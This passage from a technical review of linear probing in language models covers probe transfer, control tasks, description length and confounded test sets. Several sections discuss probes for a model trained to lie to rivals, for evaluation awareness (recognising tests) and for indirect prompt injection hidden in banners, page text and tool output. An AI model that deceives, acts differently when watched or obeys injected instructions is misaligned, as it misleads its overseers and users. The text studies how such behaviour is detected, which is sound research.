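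A successful transfer can also be misleading if the two datasets share some other feature that helps the probe. Li and Kim (2026) examined this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used difference-of-means probes on 25 models and 40 English datasets, each covering one grammatical contrast, such as agreement between subject and verb. In each model, they trained one probe per dataset and tested it on all 40, for a total of 1,600 accuracies per model. At the last token of the sentence, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher when the training and test sets belonged to the same grammatical phenomenon.

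To find out whether surface similarity explained the accuracies, they fitted a mixed-effects model. For language model $m$, training set $a$ and test set $b$, it has the form

$$\text{accuracy}_{mab} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{ab} + \beta_2 W_{ab} + \beta_3 R_{mab} + u_m + \varepsilon_{mab}$$

Here $L$ measures how much the two sets differ in sentence length, $W$ is the share of words they have in common, and $R$ is the average cosine similarity between their sentence activations. The random intercept $u_m$ allows some language models to have higher accuracy throughout. All three measures had significant effects, but after Li and Kim subtracted these effects, the accuracies were still well above those of probes trained on shuffled labels.

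The analysis makes surface similarity a less likely explanation for the transfer, but it covers only the three kinds of similarity the researchers measured. It also has no terms for the training or test set, so it treats accuracies that share either set as independent.

Li and Kim tested their grammaticality probes on datasets about properties that the probes should not detect, including plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture a sentence's content. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when the training and test datasets both concerned grammar. If the probes had merely detected odd sentences of any kind, the two rates should have been closer.

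### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Two probes with a low cosine similarity can still give similar scores, because the ordinary cosine also counts dimensions in which the texts hardly vary. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations in the target data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

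The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target texts, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 9 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But the correlation between their scores is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because most of the variance in both scores comes from the first dimension.

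Researchers predict how well a probe will transfer by training a reference probe on the target data and computing the similarity between the two probes. In the truthfulness study, a linear fit to this similarity explained 98% of the variance in the transfer AUROCs, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the analysis with three models, several layers and 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks. The linear fit explained at least 93% of the variance in every case, compared with 6% to 72% for the ordinary cosine.

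They also explain why the relationship is almost linear. Let $s$ be the difference between the average scores that the transferred probe gives to the two target classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also equally large and the reference probe separates them very well, the similarity is approximately

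$$\cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

Both quantities rise with $s$ and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The last column shows the line that fits at $s = 0$, which is $0.5 + \cos_\Sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$:

| $s$ | Similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
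| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

This explanation also implies that the method has limited practical value. If a reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels, so the similarity is close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. That correlation is another measure of how well the transferred probe works on the target data. The method also requires labelled target texts, and anyone who has those can calculate the AUROC directly. The measure is therefore mainly useful for comparing directions in a way that reflects what the probes do.

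The straight line fits less well under other conditions. When Ying and colleagues used a difference of means as the reference probe, the variance explained fell from 98% to 79%. Using only the within-class covariance reduced it to 83%. In simulations, a fixed line also fitted worse when the classes were very unequal in size or when even the best probe separated them poorly.

### Labels and the contents of each class

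Labels can also come from different sources. Srey and colleagues took Qwen3 8B's answers to questions from three datasets and labelled them with Rouge, which counts words shared with a reference answer; AlignScore, a trained model that scores factual consistency; and a language model as judge. Rouge can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is phrased differently from the reference. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. But the judge was also the study's default source of correctness labels, so some of this advantage may come from learning the judge's particular standards.

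Probe performance also depends on how the model is told to answer. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to answer multiple-choice questions directly, after a one-sentence explanation, or after long reasoning. Reasoning did not make the answers less accurate, but the probes generally did worst with the one-sentence explanations. With long reasoning, the probes partly recovered and sometimes did better than with direct answers. The researchers hypothesize that short explanations add formulaic words that carry little information about correctness.

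Some texts in a class may not contain the concept the probe is meant to detect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect which demographic group a sentence mentions, for example "man" or "woman". When all 680 sentences contained a group word, the AUROC was close to 1.0. It was about 0.70 on a second dataset of 300 sentences, where only 30% contained a group word and the rest were neutral sentences with random labels.

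Sample size changed along with the share of marked sentences, but a calculation suggests that the share accounts for most of the drop. Let $\alpha$ be the share of marked sentences in each class. Assume that the probe separates the marked sentences perfectly and gives neutral ones scores in between. If one takes a random sentence from each class, the order is correct whenever at least one of the two is marked. If neither is, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, the order is a coin toss:

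$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

For $\alpha = 0.3$, this gives 0.755. The remaining gap of about 0.05 could come from the smaller sample and the random labels in the training data. Hai and Li derive a formula that also covers imperfect separation. They report that it predicted the results when they varied the share of marked sentences and kept the sample size at 300.

Under their assumptions, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can exceed this limit, because neutral sentences contain no information about their labels. The same problem could arise in a deception dataset if researchers label every answer after a deceptive instruction as deceptive, but the model follows the instruction only some of the time. A mediocre AUROC might then reflect errors in the labels rather than a lack of information in the model's activations.

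### Properties that coincide in training

If two properties always have the same value in the training data, the labels cannot determine which one the probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

| Trial | True bit | Answer that the game requires |
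|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so training a probe for one is the same as training a probe for the other. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded, and the low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide it. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test the two sets with equal numbers, so the improvement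 may not come entirely from separating the true bit from the model's answer.

Training a probe on ally trials does not necessarily make it detect the required answer either. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The training labels were ambiguous in the same way for these models, but the probes learned to detect something different.

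Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. Jayabahu also gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions to lie to rivals and compared two probes on each version. One was retrained on that version's ally trials, and the other was trained once on a reference version and kept fixed. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the retrained probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the fixed probe's was 0.986. Across 14 instructions, the retrained probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the fixed probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Most of the apparent effect of the instructions therefore came from retraining the probe.

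The remedy is to include training examples in which the two properties differ. Language models tend to give ungrammatical sentences a lower probability, so Li and Kim trained probes on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed on ordinary test sentences, but the probes' average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

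Such examples rule out only the alternative they were chosen to test. In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe trained on both allies and rivals might still detect a copy of the bit rather than something the model inferred. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version without retraining, while probes trained on it reached 1.000.

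## Test sets that can be solved without the concept

The positive and negative texts in a test set may differ in format, length, topic or source as well as in the concept, and a probe can then score well by detecting one of these other differences. Suppose that a share $p$ of the positive texts and a share $q$ of the negative texts contain a list of answer options. A classifier that gives every text with options the same high score, and every other text the same low score, has

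$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the AUROC is 0.80. If all the positive texts have options and none of the negative texts do, it is 1.0. Whoever assembles the test set therefore determines, often unintentionally, how high a probe can score without the concept. Researchers measure this score with controls that remove the concept and keep as much of the rest of the procedure as possible.

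### Untrained networks

An early control was to probe a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs (networks that process text word by word) trained on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word, and included an untrained LSTM as the control. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, or one of 1,327 finer grammatical tags, from the network's activations at that word.

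With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained network on parts of speech, and 8 points behind on the finer tags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising which tag goes with which combination of words. With enough labels, a classifier can do this even on an untrained network, because the activations still contain information about the words the network has read. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from the activations, and these did better with the untrained network than with any trained one.

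### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Run" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

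$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They probed the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

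The linear probe and the large perceptron are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the perceptron is much better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the perceptron more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

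Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% vs. 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 vs. 26.0). On an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was almost as accurate as on the second layer (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained network, and that probes there rely on it more.

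Accuracy on the control task may depend on the model's activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy. That result would suggest the probe is unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the activations may contain the information needed to predict the tags even though the tags are random. Activations that clearly identify each word make the control task easier for any probe.

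Control tasks of this kind suit properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

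The chance level also depends on the control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between sequences but keeps each sequence of labels intact, so labels that are common at a given position remain common there. On a six-class task, its control probes were about 17.7% accurate, slightly above the 16.7% expected from uniform guessing.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang's results depend on the probe's size, and Zhang and Bowman's depend on the number of labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed accounting for both by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations.

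In the online version of this measure, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predicted probabilities to encode the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

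Suppose 1,000 labels in two classes are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. On a task with a simple pattern, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 198 bits. On a task that requires memorisation, the probability might be only 0.6 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 432 bits. Both probes end with the same performance, but the second needs more data to reach it.

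Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its random control, using a perceptron with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity is negative. The real tags still take far fewer bits to describe, because the probe learns them from less data. The description length also changes little across ten probe settings, whereas the comparison of accuracy on real and random tags depends on the setting.

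### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view of complex probes. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$, there is no reason to prefer a weak probe. The mutual information satisfies

$$I(T; R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

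where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy, the average number of bits it needs per label on new data. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy.

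They compared the activations with simpler inputs that ignore context, such as a fixed vector for each word, instead of randomising the labels. The difference in information shows what the context adds. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) later showed that controlling the labels and controlling the inputs are nearly equivalent when the control is random.

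The argument is sound if the question is whether information is present, but that question may be too easy. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A better estimate of the information also does not help if the labels coincide with the format of the texts, because the activations then contain information about the labels, and a perfect probe would find it.

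### Memorisable test items

The datasets caused part of the problem with untrained networks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 common probing datasets and measured the share of test items that a classifier could get right by remembering the same word or phrase from the training data. It ranged from 3% to 98%. They then removed these items and compared trained encoders with untrained copies.

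The following gaps between trained and untrained BERT, an early transformer, are calculated from the accuracies and percentage drops in their paper for a perceptron probe:

| Task and dataset | Memorisable items | Gap in accuracy, all items | Gap, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 97% | 14 points | 35 points |
| Named entities, CoNLL-2003 | 87% | 12 points | 29 points |
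| Grammatical links between words, Penn Treebank | 68% | 8 points | 7 points |

On the first two tasks, the memorisable items had hidden more than half of the gap, and an ordinary classifier was enough to reveal it once they were removed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets like these, though they do not reject it in general. Their result depends on the task. Removing the memorisable items did not widen the gap for grammatical links, and untrained networks lost more accuracy than trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets.

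### Surface form in an evaluation-awareness test set

Memorisation is less of a concern for the evaluation-awareness probes that Noël studied, because researchers build the direction on one set of prompts and apply it to another without training. However, the test set can favour probes that detect something other than evaluation awareness. Of its 400 items, those labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests.

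Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, to tell the testing class from the deployment class. Using 725 words and no activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items, compared with 0.515 when trained on shuffled labels. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The most useful words for the testing class included "choice" and "choices", and those for the deployment class included "write" and "message".

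The score of 0.993 shows that a probe for multiple-choice format would do about as well on this test set as a perfect probe for evaluation awareness, so the test set cannot show which of the two a probe detects. The score does not show that models fail to recognise evaluations. A model could represent both the format of a prompt and the fact that it is a test, and might even infer the second from the first. The bag-of-words classifier's score is also not comparable with the probe's, because the classifier learned from this test set's labels and the probe never saw them.

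### Why chance is not 0.5

To find out what a probe without the concept would score, Noël built control probes by the same procedure as the published ones. In a set of directions from Manek's study of evaluation awareness, each direction is the average difference between two versions of 204 questions that differ only in the answer letter. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations for the two versions of question $i$. The control reverses the sign of each difference at random:

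$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The random signs remove any consistent meaning from the direction but leave the activations, prompts, token aggregation and choice of layer unchanged. Noël generated 200 such directions for each model and each of two prompt formats in Manek's code, and scored them against the test set's real labels.

The published measure is the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over the layers, so these control probes would score zero if chance were an AUROC of 0.5. Instead, they reached 70% to 116% of the published values on average, for three reasons.

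Scoring a probe by $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ turns every chance deviation into a positive score, and selecting the best layer then picks the largest one. With 200 positive and 200 negative texts and a probe whose scores are pure noise, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.029. The median of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ is 0.02 for a single layer, but 0.05 for the best of ten independent layers and 0.07 for the best of 30. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of independent layers is usually smaller than the actual number of layers. Choosing the layer on separate data removes the selection bias.

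The third reason would remain even with one fixed layer. If the two classes of texts are very different, an arbitrary direction can separate them to some extent. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes, in $d$ dimensions. For a random direction of length 1, the expected squared difference between the projected class means is $|\delta|^2/d$, and the expected variance within a class is $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

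$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d'$ is the separation in standard deviations, and the second formula is the one given earlier for normally distributed scores. This formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer from the measured activations, and Noël observed 0.599. The match is only approximate, and the predicted separation varied widely between models while the observed AUROC hardly changed. This may be because multiple-choice questions and free-form requests have different covariances.

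A published score can still be meaningful if it is clearly above the control probes' scores, so the spread of the control scores matters as well as their average. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the published score is 0.211. With one prompt format, the control average is 0.148, and the published score is 2.07 standard deviations above it. With the other, the control average is 0.206, and the published score is only 0.18 standard deviations above it. Manek's code does not record which format produced the published score. Of the four models, one scored at least two standard deviations above its control average with the first format and two others did with the second, but none did with both. The published score for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.190, was below the control average with both formats.

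Whether a direction beats its control also depends on the type of control. Noël's second control replaces the direction with random vectors that are as similar from one layer to the next as the real directions. Between layers further apart, the random vectors become unrelated faster than the real directions do, so the search for the best layer gets more independent attempts and the control scores higher. The real directions scored below these random vectors in six of seven models, but below the controls with permuted labels in only three. Noël therefore treats the permuted labels as the main control.

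Noël also tested a second concept, whether a model will refuse a harmful request. A bag-of-words classifier again reached 0.993 on the test set. Across both concepts, probes exceeded their controls by two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept. However, the refusal probes' AUROCs were close to 1.0, which leaves little room for any probe to do better than its control.

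### Scrambled banners and harmless instructions

Controls on the texts can narrow down what a probe detects. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in the material it reads. They used recorded web tasks and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and added malicious instructions in one of three places: a banner on the screenshot, the text description of the page, or the output of a tool. Linear probes distinguished steps with an injection from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998 for the banner, 0.705 for the page description and 0.771 for the tool output.

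For comparison with the probes, a baseline classifier used only four numbers per step: its position in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. It scored 0.614 for banners and 1.000 for both kinds of text injection. The injection scores were perfect because the last number is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with added text. These scores show that the injection test sets can be solved using length, but not that the probes relied on it, since the probes had no access to the clean version and scored much lower. A more direct test replaced the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length. The probes usually gave the harmless text the higher score, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362 for distinguishing malicious from harmless text.

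For the banners, Li and colleagues kept the screenshot, position, font and colour and changed only the content. They scored the new banners with the original probe:

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

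The probe detected meaningless characters as reliably as malicious instructions and could not distinguish between the two. It could distinguish malicious banners from empty rectangles, so it responded mainly to the presence of text. The 0.718 result is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, and the probe scored the malicious banner above the harmless one in 18 of 20 tasks. But a probe that responded to malicious meaning should also have scored scrambled text lower. The scrambled banners kept the punctuation and mix of capitals of the malicious ones, which may explain their similar scores.

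With only 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.489 score runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe could still be moderately able to tell malicious banners from scrambled ones. The researchers designed these controls after seeing the 0.998 score, and they used only one model and one benchmark.

In this study, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492 on the real test labels. That rules out some faults in the procedure, but it could not have revealed the problem with the banners, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to the presence of text as well as to malicious content. A control can reveal a shortcut only if it removes the concept and leaves the shortcut in place.

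### Design rules for a benchmark

The most direct remedy is to match the surface form of the two classes, for instance by placing the same task text in both or by changing only the content of a banner. Word counts and metadata can be used to check the match without running the language model again, but the controls do require new runs. Three new banners for each of the 80 tasks in the injection study would take about 240 runs, compared with roughly 2,900 for the original data. Deciding what to match is harder. Li and colleagues had planned a harmless banner that matched the malicious one in position and shape but differed in colour, length and style. The probe scored only 0.537 on this banner, which seemed to show that it ignored harmless banners, but the probe scored 0.993 on a better-matched version. Matching can also remove cues that are part of the concept in practice. If models recognise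 tests partly by their multiple-choice format, a benchmark with matched formats cannot measure that ability.

Related items, such as rewordings of one question, steps of one task and repeated prompts, should be grouped so that they are all in the training data or all in the test data. Grouping made almost no difference to Noël's bag-of-words classifier, whose AUROC was 0.994 without it, because only five of the 400 items were repeats. Grouping matters more when repetition is common, but it leaves fewer independent observations. The injection study had about 220 test steps for each kind of injection but only 20 test tasks. Removing every memorisable item would shrink the test set even more, leaving only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test words in the Penn Treebank.

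Using several independent sources makes it less likely that the peculiarities of one corpus determine the score, provided that each source supplies both classes. If all the positive texts come from one source and all the negative texts from another, as in the evaluation-awareness test set, a probe can separate the classes by recognising the source. Finding both classes in every source takes more searching and labelling, and the sources may define the concept differently, as the corpora of learner essays in the previous section did. The number of sources also limits how precisely we can estimate a probe's performance on a new source. Leaving each of five sources out of training in turn gives only five scores.

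When researchers generate texts from templates, some templates should appear only in the test set, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising familiar wording. Each template held back makes the training data less varied, and generating more texts from the same templates does not replace writing new ones. Li and colleagues had five harmless instructions and recommend at least 20 in a range of styles. Even with that many, templates by one writer or one language model tend to resemble each other. A stricter test would use templates from someone else, but researchers would then have to check that both writers mean the same thing by the concept.

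## Comparisons between models, and reanalyses of them

Researchers can swap the prompt pair or the test set and keep everything else fixed, but swapping the model usually changes several things at once. A larger model in a series has wider activations and often more layers, and its training data may also differ. Models from different developers also have different tokenizers and chat formats. Comparing models can show that probe scores rise with size in a particular set, but not that size causes the rise.

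The probe changes along with the model. A direction from one model is meaningless in another, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions, so researchers build a new direction for each model and usually choose the best layer again. The input can also differ between models in the same series. Noël found that OLMo-2 32B does not put a start marker before the text, although the smaller OLMo-2 models do, so an average over all tokens would include an extra vector only for the smaller models.

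### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They reported that each model's largest $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ across layers rises with parameter count as a power law. Noël gives the correlation with size as 0.600.

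The researchers count 15 models but name only ten from these four families. Five of the ten are Gemma 3 models, and no other family has more than two. Gemma 3 is therefore the only family with enough sizes to show a trend by itself, and the researchers describe its largest model as an outlier. Much of the evidence for the power law must come from comparing models from different families.

They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis. In their project description, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, they had planned to study Qwen and LLaMA. The Qwen scores did not rise with model size, and the researchers suspected that the models had seen evaluation data in training (contamination). Whatever the cause, excluding a family after seeing that it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

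*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) keeps Qwen in its comparison, which covers six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The table gives the depth of the best layer on a scale from 0 (the start of the model) to 1 (the end). The last column shows how often each model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation.

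| Model | Peak AUROC | Depth of the peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
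| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The peak AUROC falls as model size increases in Gemma 2 and goes up and down in Qwen2.5. Over all 11 models, its correlation with the logarithm of size is about −0.55, the opposite sign to the earlier result. But the correlation weakens to about −0.20 without Llama 3.2 1B, which has the highest score, and Gemma 2 27B, which has the lowest.

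### The trend under 36 prompt pairs

Noël calculated the correlation between score and size separately for each of the 36 prompt pairs described earlier, using the four smallest Qwen2.5 models. The correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Three of the pairs share an evaluation text about a supervised trial and differ only in the deployment text:

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
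|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A wide range of correlations is unsurprising with only four models. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to model size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent correlations would on average range from about −0.95 to +0.95.

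To check whether the slopes were just noise from the test items, Noël computed them separately on two halves of the test set. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full test set, so each prompt pair gives a fairly repeatable slope on these four models. However, the series has only one model of each size. Retraining the 3B model from another seed might raise its score with one prompt pair and lower it with another, and resampling the test items cannot reveal that. The experiment is strong evidence that one prompt pair cannot establish a trend in Qwen2.5, but weaker evidence about what the trend would be over many models of each size.

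In the two other series that Noël tested, the correlations were again mixed in sign, but most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). These percentages don't establish a scaling law either, because the 36 pairs share 12 texts and all use the same few models.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to the choice of prompt, since both of their correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs. That range covers almost every possible value, so this is weak evidence for his explanation. Both studies also appear to have built their directions from the same 203 contrastive questions, from earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, and they used the same 400 test items. The wording of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the opposite trends.

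The choice of models is a more likely explanation, because the two main analyses have no model in common. Chat format may also have contributed. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with three chat templates, the developer's default gave a much higher peak than the other two.

### Checks on the published results

Using each model's best layer can by itself make scores rise with model size, because a model with more layers has more chances of a high score. Noël estimated how much of each score in the 2025 study could come from this selection and subtracted it. For the median model, the estimate was 30% of the published score. It hardly rose with model size, so subtracting it only reduced the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561.

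Noël says that the scaling result "survives", but this refers only to the correction for layer selection. Noël did not test control directions, which would have required the contrastive sets and new runs of 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also doesn't address the excluded family or the differences between the remaining ones. In two of the released score files, the axes for layers and test items appear to be swapped. Whether a published relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which orientation was intended, and Noël takes no position on that.

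Noël also tested the reason for excluding Qwen, which was that contamination might have raised the small models' scores. If it had, the small Qwen models should have outscored the large ones with any prompt pair, but they did so with 18 of the 36. Manek looked for contamination more directly and found that all 11 models were worse at predicting the test questions than at predicting a comparison set, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Noël points out that the two sets differ in format, which could also explain the gap. These checks don't support dropping the Qwen family, though they don't rule out contamination.

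Most of Manek's paper concerns the depth of the best layer, which is near the end of most of the smaller models and near the start of the two largest Qwen models. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers have almost the same AUROC. Noël concludes that the data are not enough to locate the peak. The relative depth of the best layer falls from 0.970 in Qwen2.5 3B to 0.021 in Qwen2.5 14B, which is a larger change than either of Noël's figures, so there may still be a real difference between those two models.

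Manek suggests that large models represent the evaluation context abstractly and early, but the best probe may simply be detecting particular tokens. Manek counts layers from one and reads the activations before each layer's attention. In a 48-layer model such as Qwen2.5 14B, a depth of 0.021 is layer 1. If the numbering is right, the best probe reads the embeddings before any layer has processed them, and an embedding depends only on its own token.

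The direction comes from the answer tokens, so at this point it would be only a difference between the embeddings of letters such as "A" and "B", which contains no information about evaluation. It could still reach an AUROC of 0.754, because only the "testing" items are multiple-choice questions.

### Lie detection in 31 models

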